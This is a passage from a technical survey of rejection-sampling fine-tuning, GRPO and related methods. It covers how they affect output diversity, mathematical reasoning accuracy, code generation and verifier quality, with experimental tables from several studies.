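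Falahati and colleagues interpret this outcome as a weighted Nash bargaining solution. This is the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement, with each gain raised to the power of that party's weight. In a mixture with share $\alpha$ for the first group's favorites, that group's gain is proportional to $\alpha$ and the other's to $1-\alpha$. With weights $q$ and $1-q$, the product is proportional to $\alpha^q(1-\alpha)^{1-q}$, which is largest at $\alpha = q$. This is a fairly weak sense of fairness, because it considers only mixtures of the two sets of favorites and the weights are just how often each group chose. The outcome also preserves variety between the groups better than variety within them, since each group's choices keep concentrating the model on that group's highest-scoring outputs.

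The requirement of a very large choice matters in practice. Suppose each group always picks its own style when at least one of the $K$ options has it. The first style's share then follows

$$a_{t+1} = q\big[1-(1-a_t)^K\big] + (1-q)\,a_t^K$$

With two options, any minority style eventually disappears. With four, the style of a group that makes 30% of the choices ends up with only 12% of the outputs, and the style of a group that makes 25% or less disappears. With 20 options, the 30% group's style keeps almost 30% of the outputs. Minority styles lose share because people can't choose a style that isn't offered, and a style with a 12% share is missing from 60% of sets of four. Minority tastes would therefore be at risk on a service that shows four images at a time, even if its users disagreed in just the way the theory requires.

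### How well plural preferences worked in experiments

Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 setup for 25 rounds, favoring one to five classes. Entropy here measures how evenly the images were spread over the ten classes, and its exponential gives an effective number of classes. FID measures distance from the real images, so lower is better.

| Favored classes | FID | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of classes |
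|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 77.6 | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 64.2 | 1.36 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 44.5 | 1.67 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 35.9 | 1.69 | 5.4 |

Using more preferences clearly preserved more variety. Part of the improvement in FID is automatic, though, because the real images span ten classes, and favoring more of those classes brings the model's output closer to the real mix. With two favored classes, the model still produced the equivalent of three, so repeated training had not yet eliminated all images outside the favored classes.

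When one preference governed 30% of the choices and the other 70%, the images were much less diverse than the theory for choices among many options predicts. A mixture in those proportions would have had an entropy of 0.61 nats, but the measured entropy was 0.04, so nearly all the images came from one class. With a 40/60 split, the measured entropy was 0.79. Too few options per choice or errors in retraining could explain the loss of diversity in the 30/70 case, and either could also occur in real use.

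The researchers also ran the loop on a language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B. In each of 30 rounds, they generated 500 answers, selected some with a helpfulness reward model, a safety classifier, or an equal mixture of the two, and applied SFT. Selecting for only one goal improved it and worsened the other, while the mixture kept both competitive. The share of distinct word pairs was about 0.60 with the mixture and 0.47 to 0.49 with a single goal. This share is a poor measure of variety in meaning, as seen in the stories from Olmo 3, so the result is modest evidence that the answers stayed varied in substance.

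### Reinforcement learning narrows image models too

Training by policy gradient also reduces diversity. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with GRPO, which compares the rewards of several images made for the same prompt. A Dirac delta is a distribution with all its probability at a single point. The reward was PickScore, a model of human preferences between images, rescaled to 0–1. Image distance in the table is the average difference between images, as measured by the DreamSim network.

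| Model | Training | Reward | Image distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 0.27 | 0.75 | 79.0 |
| | GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 36.9 |
| | GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 43.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 0.17 | 0.65 | 72.7 |
| | GRPO | 0.74 | 0.38 | 36.2 |
| | GRPO with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.40 | 39.1 |

GRPO cut the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different images, by about half in both models. The KL penalty recovered only a small part of the lost diversity.

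Liu and colleagues give two reasons. First, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the RLHF optimum moves all its probability to the best output, if there is a single best one. A curation loop approaches the same limit as the number of rounds grows. Second, a policy gradient calculates the KL penalty on images the current model generates. Once the model has nearly stopped generating some kind of image, training has almost no samples that could show that this kind is disappearing, even if the exact optimum would have kept it.

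The amount of diversity lost for a given reward can vary with the training method. Liu and colleagues' own method, DRIFT, rewards images for differing from others in their group, trains on images with similar rewards and adds noise to the prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 it reached a reward of 0.92 and an image distance of 0.57, both better than GRPO's. But DRIFT also uses DreamSim in training, so the DreamSim image distance is a less independent measure of its diversity. Its Vendi score was 44.9, barely above the 43.7 of GRPO with a KL penalty and far below the original model's 79.0.

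The study doesn't test fine-tuning on selected images, so it doesn't show which method loses more variety at the same reward. It does show a weakness of the KL penalty that mixing in real data would avoid, because real images still include examples of what the model has stopped producing.

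## RAFT and GRPO on mathematics: what the discarded samples are worth

On mathematics problems with known answers, a verifier can replace human feedback, which avoids the noisy preferences that complicated AlpacaFarm. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then get the same signal, so comparing them isolates the training algorithm. The main remaining difference is that rejection sampling discards wrong answers, while most policy gradient methods train on them.

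### When both methods take the same step

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets the two gradients side by side: both average $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and only the policy gradient multiplies it by a reward. Suppose the developer draws $n$ fresh samples and sets the reward $r_j$ to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j:\,y_j\text{ correct}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)$$

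The right side is the SFT gradient on the correct samples, apart from a constant that only changes the step size. With fresh samples and these rewards, fine-tuning on the filtered samples is the same algorithm as policy gradient.

Fine-tuning on outside demonstrations weights examples differently from fine-tuning on the model's own samples. *GFT* (2026) shows that SFT on an outside demonstration matches a policy gradient that rewards only that exact text and weights the reward by $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. If the model would write the demonstration once in a million draws, the weight is a million. The model's own samples don't need this weight, because each answer already turns up as often as its probability implies.

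The filter also leaves open how to weight prompts. Let $w$ be the share of samples that pass for a given prompt. Training on every correct sample raises the average of $w$ over prompts. Giving each prompt equal weight, however many correct samples it produced, raises the average of $\ln w$ instead, since $\nabla w/w = \nabla\ln w$. Raising $w$ from 1% to 2% on one prompt then counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100% on another.

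### What a wrong answer adds

A policy gradient usually subtracts a baseline $b$ from the reward, so if the reward is 1 for correct samples and 0 for wrong ones, their weights become $1-b$ and $-b$. Subtracting $b$ doesn't change the average gradient, because the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over all of a model's samples is zero. With unlimited samples and very small steps, training on the wrong answers would therefore add nothing.

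Real training uses a few samples per prompt and larger steps. Suppose a model can give four answers to a problem, of which A and B are correct and C and D are wrong. Each answer has an adjustable score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, as it does for tokens in language models. The table compares two gradient steps of size 1, one that reinforces a sample of A and one that penalizes a sample of C.

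| | Before | After reinforcing A | After penalizing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 40% | 61.9% | 57.5% |
| B (correct) | 10% | 7.7% | 10.7% |
| C (wrong) | 40% | 22.8% | 21.2% |
| D (wrong) | 10% | 7.7% | 10.7% |
| Total correct | 50% | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.19 | 1.03 | 1.12 |

Reinforcing A and penalizing C raise accuracy by almost the same amount, but penalizing C reduces entropy by less than half as much. Reinforcing A lowers the probability of every other answer, including the other correct one, while penalizing C raises the probability of every other answer, including the other wrong one.

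### When samples go out of date

Generating samples is slow, so developers often take several training steps on each batch, which makes training on wrong answers riskier. Raising $\log\pi_\theta(y)$ for a correct answer can go no further than zero, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but lowering it for a wrong answer can continue toward minus infinity. This hardly matters with fresh samples, because an answer that has become very rare stops appearing, but a stored wrong answer stays in the batch, and each training step lowers its probability further. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that removing the wrong answers avoids this failure but keeps the model closer to the one that generated the samples, which limits progress before the developer must sample again.

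Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain this limit with an inequality. The average reward of the current model can be written in terms of old samples from a reference model:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,R(y)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(y)\ln\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

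The second step uses $u \ge 1+\ln u$, where $u$ is the ratio of the two probabilities. If $R$ is 1 for samples that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, the right side is the SFT objective on filtered data. SFT therefore raises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. The bound is exact when the two models assign the same probabilities ($u=1$) and loosens as those probabilities diverge. If a correct answer has become ten times as likely, it contributes 10 to the true objective and 3.3 to the bound. If it has become a tenth as likely, the contributions are 0.1 and −1.3. SFT thus under-rewards the model for concentrating probability on good answers and penalizes it too heavily when any of them becomes much less likely.

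The toy problem has two levers, one that pays half the time and one that always pays. If the data came from pulling both equally often, two thirds of the successful pulls would be on the better lever. SFT on those successes would train the model to pull the better lever two thirds of the time, although the best policy always pulls it.

Qin and Springenberg's correction, importance-weighted SFT, multiplies each example by

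$$\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model in training. As $q$ approaches the current model, the bound approaches the true objective. In the lever problem, suppose the model has reached two thirds. The weights are then 4/3 for the better lever and 2/3 for the other, and the new target is 80%. A second round of pulling and filtering would give the same result, so the weights imitate new sampling with old data. They also become noisy as the models separate, and for language models Qin and Springenberg therefore keep each token's weight between 0.2 and 1.8.

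They report 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and better results than plain SFT on the same data. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Later work gives the idea moderate support. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), the weighted method behaved much like the paper's own method during training but had worse final results. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* studies a related scheme that weights tokens by their probability. This scheme has a provably tighter bound than SFT but is unstable on some tasks.

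### Four algorithms

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these differences matter in practice. Its simplest method, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with the ordinary SFT loss on the correct answers.

The other three methods all maximize the average over samples of

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\min\Big(s_t A,\ \text{clip}(s_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\Big), \qquad s_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

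Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the samples, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $s_t$ measures how much the probability of token $t$ has changed since then. The clip function limits $s_t$ to a range around 1. Once a token in a correct answer has gained more than a share $\epsilon$ of its old probability, or a token in a wrong answer has lost more than that, the sample stops pushing it further. The methods differ in the weight $A$:

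| Method | Weight of a correct answer | Weight of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT++ | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforce | 1 | −1 |
| GRPO | $\sqrt{(1-w)/w}$ | $-\sqrt{w/(1-w)}$ |

In the last row, $w$ is the share of correct answers in the group sampled for one problem. The expressions follow from GRPO's rule, which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in four is correct, it gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are correct or all are wrong, every weight is zero.

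Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) became popular after DeepSeek used it for R1. It needs no value function because it estimates the expected reward from a group of responses to the same prompt.

### How they compared

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B on Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems with known answers. Each iteration used 1,024 problems, and for RAFT and GRPO the model generated four answers to each. They tuned every method separately, then measured accuracy over 16 answers per problem on three benchmarks: Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench. The table gives the average over the three.

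| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

On Qwen, RAFT++ discarded every wrong answer and still scored only 0.2 points below GRPO, and it did better on Olympiad Bench. The correction for reused samples made a much larger difference, putting RAFT++ 3.8 points above RAFT without using any wrong answers. That gain depended on clipping. With the ratio $s_t$ but no clipping, the method did worse than plain RAFT, which the paper attributes to rare but very large ratios.

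Using wrong answers did not guarantee an advantage either. Reinforce, which uses them, scored lower than RAFT++ on both models and lower than plain RAFT on LLaMA. GRPO led RAFT++ by 0.8 points on LLaMA, a larger gap than on Qwen but still a small one.

*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, found the same near-tie on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where GRPO scored 49.07% and RAFT++ 49.06% over five benchmarks. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO led by 1.7 points.

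Part of the large gain over the untrained Qwen model may come from learning the expected format, because base models often give badly formatted answers when the prompt contains no examples.

### Learning faster and stopping sooner

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but after about 100 iterations its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues found that the entropy of RAFT++ fell much faster than GRPO's on both models, and that its improvement slowed once entropy was low and stable. They conclude that a model with low entropy rarely generates new lines of reasoning, so it produces fewer correct answers beyond those it was already likely to give.

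The four-answer example shows one way this can happen, and problems the model already solves every time probably add to the effect. GRPO gives samples from those problems zero weight, while RAFT++ keeps reinforcing whichever solutions happened to come up. With only four samples, this causes the same kind of random drift that gradually eliminates rare wordings.

Clipping can also reduce variety. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping stops the samples from raising it further, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. When the upper limit was raised to 0.28 on LLaMA, entropy became more stable and RAFT++ did better late in training. Changing the clipping rule can therefore provide some of the benefit of training on wrong answers.

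### Problems with no correct answer

To find out why GRPO beat Reinforce, Xiong and colleagues changed one part of Reinforce at a time on the LLaMA model. Removing problems whose four answers were all wrong improved training reward the most. Removing problems whose answers were all correct helped little alone. Removing both kinds gave slightly better reward and steadier entropy, and also dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing.

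On hard problems, all four sampled answers in a group are often wrong. Reinforce then lowers the probability of all four without any evidence about which other answer should become more likely. RAFT and GRPO get no training signal from such groups, because RAFT has no correct answer to train on and GRPO gives every answer a weight of zero.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's advantage over Reinforce comes mainly from ignoring all-wrong groups. But subtracting each group's average reward also gives those groups zero weight, and in their tests this step alone increased the KL divergence without improving the reward. Something about the weighting of mixed groups must matter too, but these tests do not identify it.

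Reinforce-Rej removes both kinds of group and keeps weights of 1 and −1 for the remaining samples. It scored 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on LLaMA, level with GRPO, and its gains came with less KL divergence. Wrong answers seem most useful next to a correct answer to the same problem, where the contrast shows what to change.

### More samples for harder problems

Drawing the same number of answers for every problem biases the training data toward easy problems. With eight samples each, a problem the model solves 90% of the time yields about seven correct answers on average, and one it solves 10% of the time yields fewer than one. Weighting problems equally corrects this bias on average, but the gradient for a hard problem is then noisy because it depends on very few samples.

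Yao and colleagues choose the number of samples $n_i$ for each problem to minimize this noise within a fixed total. The variance of the gradient is at most

$$\sum_i \frac{G_i^2}{p_i\,n_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the pass rate and $G_i$ the typical size of the gradient from a correct answer. The best allocation is proportional to $G_i/\sqrt{p_i}$, so halving the pass rate raises the number of samples by 41%. Taken literally, the rule would spend most of the budget on impossible problems and on problems with a wrong answer in the dataset. The method therefore uses

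$$n_i \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i + \alpha/p_i^{\,\beta-1}}}$$

with $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta \ge 2$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta = 2$ and equal gradients, a problem with a 3% pass rate gets 2.8 times as many samples as one at 50%. A problem at 0.1% gets only 0.7 times as many. A first batch of samples supplies estimates of $p_i$ and $G_i$, which the software updates every ten training steps.

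On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the new allocation raised the average accuracy of RAFT++ from 36.4% to 39.6% and that of GRPO from 38.1% to 40.4%. RAFT++ needed only a quarter to half as many training steps, though this count excludes the computation used for the first batch of samples. On the 7-billion-parameter model, final accuracy rose by only 0.1 and 0.8 points. The allocation of samples can thus matter more than the choice between RAFT++ and GRPO, at least on a small model.

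### Correct answers with bad reasoning

The verifier checks only the final answer. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's Claude to judge 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with correct final answers. Both a filter and a policy gradient reinforce these flawed samples as strongly as samples with sound reasoning.

A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, can help find correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. Ye and colleagues warn that training a generator directly on these scores leads it to exploit the reward model's errors, so they use the scores only to choose samples. Their method ranks correct and wrong answers separately and keeps the two groups as equal in number as possible. Dropping the lower-ranked half of the correct answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the roughly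 50% that dropping half at random would have removed. Although the process model was far from perfect, the method improved both accuracy and the quality of the reasoning.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Low entropy limits what later training can find, and it may also reduce the number of problems a model can solve at all. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. For a problem with pass rate $w$, it equals $1-(1-w)^k$. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and training raises seven of them to 90% while the other three fall to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 63%, but average pass@128 falls from over 99% to 70%.

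*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiers did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k=128$. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

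Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read the solutions to problems with low but nonzero accuracy. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K. Programming results support the same conclusion, since guessing rarely passes a full set of tests.

Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved pass@k slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. Pass@128 was much lower with a weak KL penalty than without one. This is surprising because the penalty is meant to preserve the original distribution, but the result comes from a single setting.

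Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and found little difference between them. They subtracted each trained model's accuracy with one attempt from the base model's pass@256, and the gaps on new problems of the same kind ranged only from 42.6 to 43.9 points. They did not test RAFT, so the comparison doesn't show whether training on correct answers alone would narrow a model more, though RAFT++'s faster loss of entropy suggests that it might.

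Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every $k$ they tested. Their evidence that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions is more limited than the pass@k results, because they tested likelihood directly on only two problems.

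Whether an ability counts as new also depends on $k$. A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts looks unsolvable at $k=256$, so training that made it solvable would count as an expansion. But with eight samples per problem, the chance of sampling a correct answer in any one pass is less than 0.1%. A curriculum, which orders problems so that earlier ones prepare the model for later ones, could raise that chance. If easier problems first raised the pass rate to 1%, the chance would be about 8%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can give a model abilities that its base model lacks. The dispute is unresolved, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change their result.

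### From right and wrong to better and worse

Because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, an answer is negative only relative to others. If four answers to a request score 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03, GRPO gives them weights of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if they had scored 0, 1, 2 and 3. It makes the first answer less likely, even though it is good, because the other three scored slightly higher. Reward model scores also provide no equivalent of the all-wrong groups that can be discarded in mathematics. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference in mathematics, but with human preferences it can turn noise into a strong training signal.

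Keeping only the highest-scoring answer also amplifies such small differences, so the loss of entropy in RAFT++ is likely to be at least as serious with a reward model.

The benefits of fresh samples and limited updates should carry over to preference training more easily, because neither depends on what the score measures. RAFT++ drew new samples in every iteration and nearly matched GRPO, which supports the view that AlpacaFarm's single round of expert iteration suffered from out-of-date samples. The result is weaker evidence that preference training can do without wrong answers, since preferences give no clean set of correct answers to imitate.

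Reinforcement learning may also have an advantage when learning from preferences that experiments on mathematics with a verifier cannot show. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) tested several explanations for why training with a reward model can beat fine-tuning directly on a fixed set of preferences. The best-supported explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn the simple rule from relatively little data, and reinforcement learning has to search only among models that do well by that rule. Filtering fresh samples with the same reward model could provide much of this benefit.

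## Code and reasoning models in 2026: how much the filter contributes

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards a model's bad samples and trains the model on the rest. Training on a large amount of its own text, sampled at particular settings, can change a model's accuracy even without the filter. Several experiments in 2026 removed the filter, weakened it by known amounts or applied it to smaller pieces of an answer, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the gain from rejection-sampling fine-tuning comes from selection.

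### Fine-tuning on raw outputs

In April 2026, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple reported in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* that fine-tuning a model on its own solutions can make it better at programming, even without running or checking them. They drew one solution from the model for each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, removed only empty responses and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They call this simple self-distillation (SSD).

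Plain random samples would give the model no reason to move, so SSD samples from an altered version of the model's distribution. It typically sets the temperature $T$ above 1 and uses truncation to remove unlikely tokens. Top-k truncation keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. If $p$ is the original model's distribution at some position and $S$ the set of tokens that survive, the student's target is

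$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{u\in S} p(u)^{1/T}} \quad \text{for } v \text{ in } S$$

and zero for every other token.

The effect depends on the position in the program. Zhang and colleagues call a position a lock if only one token fits, as after "if n ==", and a fork if several tokens lead to workable programs, as at the start of a function. A developer might sample at a temperature of 1.5, keep the top five tokens and then apply a top-p threshold of 95%.

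| Position | Token | Original model | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | The right token | 95% | 100% |
| | 50 wrong tokens together | 5% | 0% |
| Fork | First approach | 50% | 43.6% |
| | Second approach | 25% | 27.5% |
| | Third approach | 15% | 19.5% |
| | Fourth approach | 5% | 9.4% |
| | 50 unsuitable tokens together | 5% | 0% |

The same settings make the choice at the lock certain and spread probability more evenly across the options at the fork. Small changes at locks matter because a program contains many locks. If a model has a 0.5% chance of a fatal error at each of 100 locks, 61% of its programs will have no fatal errors. Reducing the chance to 0.1% raises that share to 90%.

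The researchers tested six models on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent competition problems. The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of five attempts.

| Model | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% → 55.3% | 53.5% → 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 56.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% → 74.4% | 86.1% → 88.0% |
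| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% → 16.2% | 23.0% → 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% → 57.8% | 67.5% → 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% → 68.2% | 76.7% → 80.2% |

All six models improved, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained most on hard problems, where its single-attempt score rose from 18.3% to 33.6%. Only the four Qwen models gained more with five attempts than with one, which suggests that their solutions became more varied.

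### Why raw outputs can help

Part of the gain might come from better sampling settings at test time. Zhang and colleagues checked this by running the original models at many temperatures. Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5%, and its fine-tuned version scored 11.8 points above the best of these results. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the advantage was only 1.1 points.

The proposed explanation is that a single temperature has to serve every position. A low temperature protects the locks but makes the model choose the same approach at every fork, while a high one brings back wrong tokens at the locks. Training removes the wrong tokens, so the developer can then raise the temperature to explore the forks safely. Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct fit this account. After training, the most likely tokens held more of the total probability, and raising the temperature spread the choice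 among them more than it did in the original model.

But this can't be the whole explanation. If the student matched its target perfectly, at temperature 1 it would behave exactly like the original model sampled with the training settings. The sweep varied temperature but kept each model's recommended truncation, so another decoding rule might still recover much of the gain.

The gain depends little on correct programs, as a test with deliberately bad data shows. The researchers sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at a temperature of 2 with no truncation, and about 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code. Many began sensibly and then turned into a mixture of languages. Fine-tuning on this text still raised the single-attempt score from 42.4% to 48.1%, provided that the developer truncated sampling at test time. A model that fit this data perfectly would behave like the original model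 at a very high temperature. Unless the original also scores well at that temperature, some of the improvement must come from how an imperfect fit generalizes.

These results make the model before fine-tuning a poor baseline for measuring how much filtering helps. If fine-tuning on a filtered dataset raises a model's score by five points, fine-tuning on unfiltered samples generated with the same settings might have raised it by three, or by six. This problem affects the comparison between RAFT++ and GRPO less, because both trained on the model's own samples. But their large gains over the starting model may not come entirely from information about which answers were right.

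### A filter that checks whether a game starts

Selection was decisive in another experiment, from July 2026. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, trained Qwen3-14B to turn a one-paragraph brief into a complete project for Godot, a game engine. A single faulty script or missing file can stop such a project from running. The filter starts each project without a display and accepts it only if the engine reports no errors and the project has at least three files.

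The benchmark's judge is a GPT-5.5 model that looks at the running game, but using a learned judge risks over-optimization. Replacing plain colored rectangles with artwork, without changing the code, raised the judge's art score to 1.8 times the original, and randomly chosen pictures raised it as much as suitable ones.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 111 reference projects from ten families of games. In each of three rounds, they used the latest model to generate eight projects per training brief, kept those that launched, added them to the reference projects and trained again from the base model. The filter let through 67 projects in the first round, 123 in the second and 186 in the third. They tested the model on 25 tasks from four other families, such as horror and puzzle games.

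| Training | Projects that launch | Tasks with at least one launch in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference projects only | 8.8% | 84% |
| One round | 13.6% | 88% |
| Two rounds | 30.9% | 100% |
| Three rounds | 42.2% | 100% |
| One round with a lenient filter | 8.6% | 84% |
| Extra copies of reference projects | 5.6% | 84% |

The lenient filter only opened the project and did not treat coding errors as fatal. It accepted 887 of 888 samples, so training on what it accepted was close to training without a filter. With the same number of projects as in the first round, the entire gain disappeared. This shows that training a model on its own output doesn't automatically improve it. The finding is consistent with Apple's result, which depended on altering the sampling distribution.

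The launch rate overstates how much the games improved. A judge that was not used in training counted projects that both launched and followed the brief. These rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 samples, but the launch rate rose faster, so the share of launched projects that followed the brief fell from about 57% to 34%. The filter did not use the brief, so it could not favor projects that followed it.

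### The price of wrong answers

A launch check is either on or off, so Zhou and colleagues used programming problems to vary the filter's precision, the share of accepted samples that are correct. They started with Qwen3-4B, lightly fine-tuned on 300 solutions to introductory problems from APPS, a programming dataset. From programs this model wrote, they built training sets of 1,300 programs each, with a known share that passed every test. The problems, the number of programs and the reference solutions were the same for every set. The table averages results from 23 training runs, tested on 470 new problems.

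| Correct programs in the training set | Gain (points) | Gain if proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to precision. In a separate experiment at the bottom of the precision scale, training only on programs that had valid syntax but failed at least one test lowered the single-attempt score by 0.1 points and the share of problems solved in eight attempts by 3.2 points. This suggests that wrong programs did little direct harm to single-attempt accuracy and limited the gain mainly by taking the place of correct ones, but did more harm to the range of problems the model could solve.

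A filter can also err by rejecting correct programs. When the researchers hid three quarters of the correct programs for each problem and filled the training set from the rest, the score fell by only 0.03 points. Filling a quarter of the training set with wrong programs lowered it by 1.6 points. A strict filter is therefore preferable, as long as enough samples pass it. The researchers ensured this by drawing 48 programs per problem and keeping each problem's share of the training set fixed. A strict filter can do harm when it removes every answer to the hardest problems, as Meta found with Llama 3.

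When a verifier rejects a correct answer, a filter leaves it out of the training set, but GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, gives it a negative weight and makes it less likely. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using GRPO and a verifier that wrongly failed a quarter of the correct programs. During training, 60.8% of the model's samples were actually correct, compared with 69.6% under an accurate verifier. On new problems, the model scored 1.9 points lower than one trained with GRPO and a verifier that passed a quarter of the wrong programs, but the uncertainty range included zero. If the result holds, filtering has an advantage when a strict verifier often rejects correct work.

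Drawing more samples does not make up for a weak filter. Going from 8 to 32 programs per problem added 1.6 points when the filter required every test to pass. When the filter accepted only programs that passed at least half the tests but not all, the extra samples added 0.3 points, which could be noise. The strict filter with 8 samples beat the partial filter with 32.

### A model that filters its own answers

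Many questions have no launch check or test suite. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, used the same Qwen3 model to write and judge the answers, without reference solutions or outside tools. For each question the model writes eight solutions, and each solution must pass three kinds of check:

1. Consistency: the model reads the solution, guesses the question it answers and compares the guess with the real question.
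2. Facts and logic: the model looks for false statements and faulty steps.
3. Correctness: the model decides whether the final answer is right.

In the main version, the software runs each of three checks five times and keeps the solution only if all 15 verdicts are favorable. If the verdicts were independent, a good solution with a 95% chance of a favorable verdict each time would pass 46% of the time, and a bad one with a 70% chance would pass 0.5% of the time. Verdicts from one model are not independent, though, because the misconception that caused an error can also make the model approve that error five times in a row.

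The average gains, in percentage points over two test sets per subject, were:

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

On mathematics problems, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.4 points with the full set of checks, compared with 4.9 when the only check was asking five times whether the solution was correct. Since the method used no outside information, the improvement must come from abilities the model already had, including the ability to recognize mistakes it makes when writing.

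On programming, the 4-billion-parameter model got worse when it trained on its own unfiltered solutions. This appears to conflict with Apple's SSD results, probably because the sampling settings differed. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes the training target narrower than the model's own distribution, while SSD typically uses a temperature above 1. The two projects also used different versions of the model and different problems. No experiment has yet tested each temperature with and without self-checking, so it isn't known whether the gains from the two methods would add up.

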